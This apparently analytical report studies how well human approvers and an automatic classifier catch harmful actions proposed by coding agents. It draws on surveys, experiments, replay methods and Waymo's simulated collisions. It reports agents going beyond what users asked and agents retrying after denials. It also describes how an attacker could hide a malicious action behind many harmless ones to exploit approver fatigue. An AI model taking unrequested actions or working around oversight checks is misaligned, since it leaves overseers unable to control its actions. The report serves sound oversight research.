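Changes in the approval rate are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic put the rate at 93% in March 2026, which means the share of prompts that users refused had more than halved in five months. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer actions that users disliked. The users who objected most to prompts may also have switched to auto mode or bypass mode, leaving a different group to answer them.

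The 3% refusal rate is still useful as a baseline. A user who refused 3% of prompts at random would refuse about 3% of dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6% of them, so they seem to have been somewhat able to tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones. After 50 prompts, they refused about 5% of dangerous commands, which is not far above the baseline. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from real users, and Anthropic gave no refusal rate for the testers' ordinary prompts.

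Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users see it before any work is done, when changing direction is easy. They may also reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions either. It does show that the users who approve nearly every command are willing to refuse when they have something they can judge.

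Intervention counts have a similar problem. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could mean that the agent made fewer errors or that staff caught fewer of them. Suppose that each intervention corrected one error and that staff at first caught 80% of errors. Each session then had 6.75 errors, of which staff missed 1.35. If staff still caught 80% after the fall, the agent was making about 4.1 errors per session and staff missed about 0.8 of them, a drop of more than a third in missed errors. If the agent made as many errors as before, staff caught only 49% and missed almost 3.5, about two and a half times as many as at first.

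Users also often intervene for reasons unrelated to danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about why they step in. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Another 51% said it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An agent that understood instructions better would therefore need fewer interventions, even if it proposed harmful commands just as often.

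### How developers describe their own reviewing

Surveys can show how many people look closely and what they look at, but they can't measure what share of harmful commands people catch, because people don't know which ones they approved by mistake.

Wu and colleagues recruited their respondents through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific in August and September 2026. They asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review, and 64% did so often for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external interfaces or connected tools.

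Respondents who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful with commands. Among the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The fact that a team reviews all its code is therefore a weak reason to trust an agent's supervised record. A command that deletes data or sends a password elsewhere may leave no trace in the code the team later reads.

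Respondents who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to sensitive files or regulated data, or changes to production settings. Those who let their agents work more independently tended to approve more actions without close review and did not compensate with other safeguards.

Respondents who knew about the dangers weren't more careful about approving actions either. Of the 147 who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more. People who approve freely may see more things go wrong, but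 a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

Respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey described themselves as somewhat more attentive. Of these, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default, with some choosing more than one answer. About a third said they focused on the file named in the request, and a quarter on the command or its title. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people may not notice or admit the change.

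Respondents also checked some actions more closely than others. About 77% looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at anything unexpected. Some refused whole categories of request. 56% would never grant administrator access, and 23% would never let an agent delete files. A respondent who keeps to such a rule catches every harmful command of that kind, even when tired and even if their average catch rate is low.

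About a third to a half of developers describe reviewing that should catch a good share of dangerous commands, or at least of the kinds they worry about. Anthropic's testers, however, caught 13.6% of commands that were meant to look dangerous. The gap is probably partly because the testers were less careful than working developers and partly because developers overestimate how carefully they read. The surveys don't show how much each contributes.

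### Experiments with higher catch rates

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a catch rate more than four times as high in a very different setting. The participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

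The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused 142 of 238 such requests, or 60%. They approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't refusing indiscriminately. The refusal rate varied widely between actions. Only 12% refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Several differences could explain why people without technical training did so much better than paid software testers. Each prompt stated in plain language what would happen, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, so participants didn't have to work out the effect of a shell command. The session lasted only minutes. Seven of the 18 requests were out of bounds, so participants were regularly reminded that refusing was sometimes right. A developer may go through hundreds of prompts without meeting a harmful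 one.

Any catch rate also depends on who decides which actions were harmful. Yan counted the airport call as a failure to block because nobody had asked for it, but most participants evidently thought it was helpful. Excluding the call raises the catch rate to 68%. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87, so an approver might score well against one set of labels and badly against the other.

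In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, and they judged its finished code instead of its commands. They found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The rate was 17% among the six beginners, 39% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57% among the seven advanced ones. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The rate also varied by task, from 8% on one to 75% on another.

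In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done at least one check beyond the automated one that the study required. But their checks produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and participants misread that evidence in five of them. After 79% of the misses, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Reviewers and what they judged | Catch rate | Removal factor |
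|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers, a planted dangerous command | 13.6% | 1.16 |
| The testers who had answered 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 1.05 |
| 36 programmers, hidden defects in finished code | 39% | 1.7 |
| The seven advanced programmers among them | 57% | 2.3 |
| 34 people outside software, unrequested actions in plain language | 60% | 2.5 |

Even the highest of these factors is modest, since harm would increase only 2.5-fold if such reviewers stopped reviewing. But none of the experiments tested a developer approving commands on a system they were responsible for, which is the case that matters most for a production server.

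Better displays might help approvers catch more errors, but more information doesn't guarantee it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of presenting the work of an agent that operates a web browser, with 12 people in each of three studies. In the first, the agent kept a detailed log of its steps, but participants still missed small errors with real consequences. One trusted a log entry that said three items were in a shopping basket when the browser showed two. In the last study, a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to how often they judged the result correctly. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the earlier display.

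### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after receiving many. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* connects it with older research on automation. People who supervise a reliable automatic system monitor it less, and they tend to accept its suggestions even when these are wrong. The paper also points out that someone using a coding agent has to both get the task done and check the agent, and each approval prompt interrupts the task. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

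Turan built a simulation of how fatigue might affect safety. In the notation used here, the catch rate after an approver has answered ℓ prompts is

c(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the approver's capacity, the number of prompts they can answer before they start to tire. Up to that point they catch every harmful command. Each further prompt lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. An approver with a capacity of 25 would catch 60% at the 45th prompt and 20% from the 65th onwards.

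The simulation ran this approver on the 125 labelled actions, 83 of which Turan judged to need approval or blocking. An automatic guard gave each action a risk score, let the low-scoring ones run and sent the rest to the approver. A dangerous action could get through if the guard let it run or the approver was too tired to notice it. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the safest share of actions to send to the approver.

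| Approver's capacity (C) | Safest share to send for approval | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the approver sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for approval was less safe than sending about two-thirds, because the harmless actions used up attention that the approver needed for the dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind harmless ones. In another simulation, the guard sent 88% of routine actions for approval, and the approver let through a malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones in 40% of cases. When the guard sent only 26% of routine actions, the attack failed until the attacker had added around 100 harmless actions.

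Turan makes clear that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. The only available human figures suggest that the curve greatly overestimates how many dangerous commands approvers catch. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of them early in a session, less than the approver in Turan's model catches when completely exhausted.

Even with the lower figures, fewer prompts could still reduce harm, but by less. Suppose that cutting the number of prompts meant an approver caught 17% of the harmful commands they reviewed instead of 5%. Harm would fall as long as the person still reviewed at least 30% of the harmful commands, since 17% of 30% is about 5%. If the person still reviewed all of them, the share of harmful commands that run would fall from 95% to 83%, which is the largest possible reduction.

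Yan's results give another reason to doubt the fatigue explanation. In a second group, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and participants answered prompts only for the other ten, which included all seven unrequested actions. They refused 54% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the people who answered all 18 prompts. A third group set rules in advance and then answered about 11 prompts on average. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them, but people who had banned a category outright never saw its prompts, so those who did see them were more permissive. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so these results don't refute the fatigue explanation. They do show that people with fewer prompts don't automatically examine each one more carefully.

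A recent failure can make people more alert, perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If the effect holds for command approval, approvers would catch fewer dangerous actions after a long stretch without accidents, and the later part of a clean record would depend more on the agent and less on the approver than the earlier part.

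### Typical users and careful experts

The 13.6% average could come from very different mixes of people. All the testers might have had the same chance of catching the planted command, about one in seven. Or 90% of them might have had a 5% chance and the other 10% a 91% chance, which gives the same average. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases because each person saw only one planted command.

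If approval disappeared for all users, executed harm would rise by a factor of 1.16 in either case, provided that the agent proposes harmful actions equally often to everyone. The effect on an individual team depends on how careful it is. In the second case, harm would rise by a factor of 1.05 for the careless majority and 11 for the careful minority, so a careful team that relied on the average would greatly underestimate the harm from no longer approving commands.

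Some approvers do seem to be careful. Advanced programmers caught more than three times as many hidden defects as beginners, although only seven advanced programmers took part. Some people refuse administrator access or deletions on principle. Anthropic's test set for auto mode includes 52 real cases in which Claude Code went beyond what the user wanted, and some of these came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. Anthropic's engineers therefore stop some harmful proposals in ordinary work, but the test set doesn't measure how many they miss.

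Anthropic itself makes an exception for careful approvers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Both documents promote the classifier, so Anthropic had little reason to concede this unless it believed it.

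High stakes don't reliably produce careful approval, however. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. Careful review also takes time. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Nobody can spend minutes on each of several hundred prompts a day, so a high catch rate is most plausible for an expert who sees a few consequential requests, such as changes to a production database, and has time to investigate each one.

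A team could check its own logs to find out which kind of approver it has been, but many teams may not keep them. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

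## How a refusal changes the rest of a run, and how replay measures it

Even a log of every refusal would miss some of the errors that an approver prevented. When the approver refuses an action, the agent does something else, and errors that would have followed from the refused action never happen. The removal factor leaves out these later errors because it counts only the refused actions.

### One refusal that prevents three later errors

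Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent can't connect to the test database, so it proposes to overwrite the only copy of the user's settings file with an older one from the repository. The older file points to the production database. The user refuses and explains why, and the agent starts the test database instead. If the user had approved, the agent would have lost the settings and then run three routine test commands on the production database, which would have changed the structure of its tables, loaded invented customers into them and emptied them when the test finished.

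Suppose the month's log contains five harmful proposals. The user refused four, including the one to overwrite the settings, and approved the fifth. The catch rate is 80%, which gives a removal factor of 5 and an estimate of five harmful actions, instead of one, if approval hadn't been required. The true figure is eight, because overwriting the settings would have led to three more. Labelling every refusal in the log wouldn't reveal those three, because the agent never proposed them.

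In general, if each refused harmful proposal would have led to k further harmful actions on average, removing approval multiplies harm by

(1 + ck) / (1 − c)

In the example, four refusals prevented three later errors, so k, the average per refusal, is 0.75 and the factor is 8. If each refusal had prevented three later errors, the factor would be 17. The correction also matters when approvers are inattentive. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, and at that rate a k of 3 raises the factor from 1.16 to 1.6.

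A refusal can also make things worse. An agent that is not allowed to install a well-tested encryption library might write its own and get it wrong. Even a small risk of this could add up over many refusals of harmless actions. If a user refuses 250 harmless commands and one refusal in 50 leads to a bad workaround, the approval step has caused five errors that would not have happened without it.

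### What agents do after a refusal

The available experiments use automatic gates in place of people. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked each tool call against a formal policy and blocked violations. Five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, handled customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate and 68.9% when the gate told them only that a blocked call had not run. They completed 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

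Giving reasons helped four of the five models, but the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. These differences are uncertain because each task ran only once per condition and the runs could diverge before the gate blocked anything.

The gate blocked 1,702 calls across the two gated conditions. In the ungated condition, Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 forbidden calls that ran and changed something. Many of the blocked calls would probably have failed anyway, and some repeated a call the gate had already blocked. So the number of refusals in a log can greatly overstate how many harmful actions would have run without them, even though the log leaves out later errors.

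Agents often keep trying after a refusal. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested one model on 70 cases with planted attacks. After a bare denial, the agent made 4.3 more tool calls on average. In 70% of the cases with a denial, it was denied at least once more. It still completed the user's task in about a third of the cases with a denial.

The effect of a refusal depends on the model. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool could refuse a query instead of returning irrelevant passages. When it could refuse, three models declined to answer 84% of unanswerable questions, up from 24%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A search tool has less authority than a user, so the two Claude models might well respond more to a person's refusal. Still, k measured with one agent is a poor estimate of k for another.

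A person's refusal may have a different effect again, since in Claude Code a bare "no" usually leaves the next step to the user.

### Longer runs without pauses

Permission prompts also make the agent wait, which gives the user a chance to notice that the work has gone wrong, even when the command awaiting approval is harmless. Without those pauses, an agent can do much more work based on a mistaken assumption.

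Suppose an error enters at a random point in a run of 200 actions, and every later action relies on it. If the run never pauses, the error affects 100 actions on average. If the run pauses after every 20 actions for a person to check the work, and that person always notices the error, the average falls to 10. If the person notices it only half the time at each pause, the average is about 26. So even a quite inattentive supervisor can reduce the number of actions that rely on an error.

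Errors tend to enter early. In 88 failed runs by teams of agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that the median error occurred 18% of the way through, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. Of all 95 failed runs in the study, 72% contained evidence against the error before the end, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model made these judgements. Unsupervised agents can therefore overlook evidence for a long time, but no people took part in the runs, so the study can't show how often a person would have noticed it.

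Stopping one action may leave the underlying mistake in place. Some of the agents detected that they were stuck and changed their next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem returned in another form. A refusal is more likely to correct such a belief if it includes an explanation.

### Review at the end of a task and during it

The effect of removing review is easier to calculate when the review happens after the agent has finished. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, point out that saved runs are then enough, because the decision to review a result can't change how the agent produced it. Suppose an agent wrote 100 code changes, 30 of them were faulty, and a reviewer rejected 20 of the faulty ones. Without the reviewer, the team would have accepted 30 faulty changes instead of 10. If rejected changes went back to the agent for another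 attempt, the calculation covers only the first attempts.

Permission prompts come during the task, so each answer affects what the agent sees and does next. To find out what would have happened with a different answer, somebody has to run the agent again or simulate the run.

The user's recorded replies are of limited use in a replay because they may not fit what the new agent does. For example, a message objecting to a premature commit makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything. When Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed real coding sessions with new agents in *SWE-WhatIf*, they therefore had a language model play the user, based on what the real user had wanted and objected to.

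Across 89 sessions, the simulated user's replies scored 53 out of 100 for similarity to the real user's. Kim and colleagues then replayed each session with one agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and another that avoided them. The agent that avoided them won 66% of the comparisons, which counted the work completed and the number of messages the user had to send. If the simulated user couldn't tell the agents apart, that figure would have been 50%.

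In 52% of replays, the simulated user also asked for work that the real user had never requested. Another simulator, which kept to the recorded messages, mostly accepted whatever the agent did once the run diverged from the recording, so it would approve too many actions if used in place of a human approver.

### The ReplayRCA protocol

Counterfactual replay means restoring the state before an action and running a different action to see what would have followed. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026) presents a test based on this method. The agents in the test work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they look up orders, issue refunds, send emails and adjust stock. At the end, a program compares the state of the shop with the correct result, down to the cent.

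The protocol has four steps:

1. The program re-executes the recorded actions up to a chosen point and checks that every result matches the recording exactly.
2. It runs a replacement action instead of the agent's own and shows the agent the result.
3. The same agent continues alone until it says it has finished or reaches the step limit. The program repeats this five times from the same point, because the model's choices vary.
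4. As a placebo, the program replays the agent's original action at the same point, again with five continuations.

The score is the share of continuations that succeed after the replacement minus the share that succeed after the original action. Replaying the original action serves as a placebo. Agents sometimes succeed on a second try without help, and without the placebo a useless correction could get credit for those successes. When Canale and Soulis chose steps at random in failed runs and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

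In one failed run, an agent had paid compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Canale and Soulis showed the full run to 13 models and asked each for one correction. Seven models rewrote the email so that all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the original email, a gain of 80 percentage points. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the original refund, a drop of 60 percentage points. Five continuations give only a rough estimate, but a mistaken refusal could do this kind of harm.

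### Live oversight of 87 runs

In the other half of the test, a supervising model followed each run without knowing how it would end. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or, once per run, replace the action. Without intervention, 62 of the 87 runs would have failed and 25 would have succeeded.

| Supervisor | Failing runs where it intervened | Gain in success on failing runs | Interventions on succeeding runs | Net score over all runs |
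|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

The net score deducts five points for every intervention. Its margin of error is about nine points either way, so the ranking of the supervisors is uncertain.

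The supervisors intervened in nearly all the failing runs, but many of those runs still failed. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the smallest gain, tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order. The agent still made the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. When the same model saw the whole run and knew it had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points on the same 62 runs.

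The agent also decides what to do after a human refusal, so a high catch rate doesn't guarantee that the rest of the run goes well. A refusal that stops a deletion still prevents damage even if the agent never finishes the task, but a score based on task success doesn't count that.

Mistaken interventions did almost no harm in these runs. On runs that were already succeeding, their average effect was between zero and 0.8 points in the agent's favour. The supervisor had usually replaced the agent's refund or email with its own, and the agent then completed the task. A refusal that blocks a necessary command without offering an alternative could do more harm.

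The size of these effects won't carry over directly to coding agents. Canale and Soulis kept only runs that ended the same way at least four times out of five when replayed, so runs that could easily have gone either way are missing. All the agents were small models, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures. The supervisors also couldn't explain anything to the agent, because the program discarded or shortened free text, whereas a coding agent's user can type a reason.

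The shop is also deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. Nobody else changes the orders while the agent works, no outside service goes down, and no customer replies to an email. A program can therefore restore the shop exactly by repeating the recorded actions. By contrast, a company's live systems change all the time, and some actions have effects outside the company.

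### Running the action that a person refused

In the live test, the placebo lets the agent's own action go ahead, which shows what happens without supervision. The record of a human approver lacks this comparison because it contains the refusal and what followed, but not the run in which the user said yes.

A team could produce the missing run by turning the protocol round. It would restore the files, the databases and the agent's conversation to their state just before the refusal, in an isolated copy. There it would run the refused action, let the same model continue five times, and count the harmful actions. As a placebo, it would replay the refusal with the user's original words and let the model continue another five times. Then

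harm prevented = average harmful actions after running the action − average after refusing it

For the overwritten settings file, the result would be about four, one for the refused action and three for the commands that followed. Counting from the log alone would give only one. The average difference between the two counts, over all refused harmful proposals, estimates k. The same procedure, applied to refusals of harmless actions, would give a negative result if those refusals led to bad workarounds.

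A person or a program also has to answer the prompts that come up later in each continuation. To isolate the effect of a single refusal, the team needs the same approver in both sets of continuations, which in practice means a simulated user with the weaknesses that Kim and colleagues found. To measure the effect of ending approval altogether, the team can let every later action run in the first set and keep the simulated approver in the second. It should then start only from the first refusal in each session. A run without approval from that point already includes the damage that later refusals prevented, so starting from those refusals as well would count some of the prevented errors twice.

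Five continuations are too few to rule out rare disasters. If none of the five causes harm, the chance of harm could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Refusals that may have prevented severe damage therefore need many more continuations than refusals of minor edits.

The team must also cut the isolated copy off from outside services. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that agents restored from a checkpoint can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. The team would have to replace the payment service with a stand-in, and the result would depend on how closely the stand-in matched the real service. The team would also need the same model version, which the vendor may have withdrawn.

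### Waymo's simulated collisions

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same gap in their records. Waymo tested its cars with trained operators in the driver's seat who could take over at any time, so the cars' collision record left out the collisions that the operators had avoided.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) used simulation to estimate how many collisions human operators had prevented by taking over. The data covered 6.1 million miles driven with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel from January 2019 to September 2020. The paper counted every contact with another road user or object, however slight.

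| | Actual | Simulated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Contacts severe enough to set off an airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, but they would have been worse if the operator hadn't taken over, so Schwall and colleagues counted the simulated version. In total, the cars were involved in 20 real contacts, and operators avoided another 27. Excluding one real contact that happened without an operator and was severe enough to set off an airbag, there were 19 contacts, and there would have been an estimated 46 if there had been no operators, a removal factor of 2.4. Airbag-level collisions would have risen from two to seven, a factor of 3.5, which is very uncertain because the numbers are so small.

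More than 99.9% of takeovers would not have ended in contact. Operators must therefore have taken over more than 27,000 times, often for reasons unrelated to safety. Treating each takeover as an avoided collision would have made the software look about a thousand times more dangerous than the simulation did.

For each takeover, the simulation started from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and ran the software version that had been in the car for only the next few seconds. It first replayed everyone else's movements as recorded. If the simulated car's path crossed somebody's recorded path, a model of human reactions predicted how that person would have braked or swerved.

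This correction was necessary because other people had reacted to what the operator did. For example, if the software would have slowed for a pedestrian but the operator kept driving, the car behind had no reason to brake. A simulation that copied that car's recorded path might show it hitting Waymo's car, although its driver would probably have slowed down too.

The model gave each road user a single predictable reaction, though real people differ in how quickly they respond. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that collisions might have happened where the simulation showed none. They estimated severity from the first impact only. The reaction models were Waymo's own, and outsiders couldn't check them. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor real driving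 is enough on its own to decide that a car is ready.

### Comparison with the driverless record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver, 92.1 million of them in Phoenix. The table compares collisions there that were severe enough to deploy an airbag. The 2019 rates are calculated from the counts above.

| Phoenix area | Airbag-level collisions per million miles |
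|---|---|
| 2019, with operators, actual collisions only | 0.33 |
| 2019, with simulated collisions added | 1.15 |
| Driverless cars, through June 2026 | 0.30 |
| Human drivers, Waymo's current benchmark | 1.32 |

In 2019, the supervised record alone would have made the cars look four times as safe as human drivers. With the simulated collisions added, the two were about equally safe. This shows how much safer a supervised record can make a system look than it is, though the comparison with human drivers is rough because Waymo adjusts the benchmark to the areas where it drives now.

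The later driverless rate is close to the 2019 rate with operators, but Waymo kept changing the software for years afterwards, so the similarity doesn't show that the operators made no difference. Because seven collisions is a small sample, the true rate behind them could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.4 per million miles. The driverless rate is below that range, so the software improved, the simulation was too pessimistic, or both, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

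The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, independently checked the driverless record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Of the 89 such crashes involving Waymo's cars, IIHS treated separately the 25 that happened while a person was supervising. Companies have to report their crashes, but not their mileage or whether a person was supervising, so IIHS could calculate a driverless rate only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

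### Traffic and live computer systems

Traffic is easier to simulate than a company's live systems. A collision usually happens within seconds of the decision that caused it, cars obey known physics, and people on the road can do little more than brake or swerve. The car's sensors also record most of what matters. Damage from a deleted database table depends on backups, which other programs read the table, and what staff do when they notice, and it may go undiscovered for weeks. Waymo's simulation could stop at the first impact, but in the settings file example, the three commands that followed did most of the damage.

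Waymo's operators were also steadier approvers than a developer who answers hundreds of prompts a day. Waymo selected them for their good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness. Even an accurate estimate of how many collisions they prevented would reveal little about such a developer.

Code is in one respect easier to replay than traffic. A team can copy a repository and a small test database exactly, and it doesn't have to model human reactions to see whether a command deletes a file. Replay should therefore work well for refused edits and for commands that stay inside a container. It works least well for refused changes to production systems, where a wrong estimate would do the most harm.

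## When a classifier replaces the human approver

Since August 2026, many Claude Code users have let a classifier approve actions instead of running the agent without approval. Whether harm rises or falls after the switch depends mainly on whether the classifier catches a larger share of harmful actions than the user did.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks each action against the user's allow, ask and deny rules, ignoring any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python*)`. It then lets read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory run without review, except edits to protected paths such as the `.git` folder and shell start-up files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools.

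Anthropic described the classifier in March 2026 as working in two stages. First, a fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a one-word verdict. Most actions pass this filter and run. If the filter flags an action, the model receives the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and Anthropic now lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default.

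The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left these out because the agent's explanations, or hostile text in a file, could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. As a result, the classifier lacks some useful context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

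When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. An auto-mode record can therefore include a few actions that a person approved.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted.

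The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 30%, so the classifier might miss anywhere from one such action in 11 to nearly one in three.

The interval accounts only for chance, but the way Anthropic built the test set could also bias the result. Each case came from a session in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those if it tends to miss the same things people do. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these cases and rejected a version of the classifier that included the agent's explanations and tool results, partly because that version scored worse on them. Using a test set to guide the design usually makes the finished system look somewhat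 better than it is.

The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut the wrong blocks by a factor of about 20 but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user might have said "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent could overwrite the branch's history.

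At Anthropic's error rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), the software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May included a block, which the article presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. Wrong blocks alone could account for that figure. Classifier blocks therefore need the same labelling as human refusals before anyone counts them as harmful proposals.

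### The classifier and the testers on the same commands

In the August experiment, 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. By subtraction, testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands and both allowed the remaining 110.

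| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If the testers and auto mode had erred independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands were probably harder for both people and the classifier to recognise as dangerous. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a person who reviews like these testers would add almost nothing to the classifier.

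The planted commands may have been easy for the classifier to catch. Many probably had nothing to do with the user's request, and under auto mode's instructions, whatever the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. In the 52 real cases, the agent was trying to do what the user wanted and went too far, which is harder to judge.

### The ratio of new to old harm

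The executed-harm rate is p(1 − c) with either approver. If the agent proposes the same actions in both cases, p cancels out:

new harm / old harm = (1 − c_classifier) / (1 − c_human)

For the testers, the ratio is 116/910, or about one eighth. If a reviewer misses 5% of harmful proposals and a classifier misses 17%, the ratio is 0.17/0.05, or 3.4.

| Share of harmful proposals the person caught | Ratio if the classifier misses 11% | Ratio if it misses 17% |
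|---|---|---|
| 0% (bypass mode) | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 13.6% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 83% | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 3.4 |

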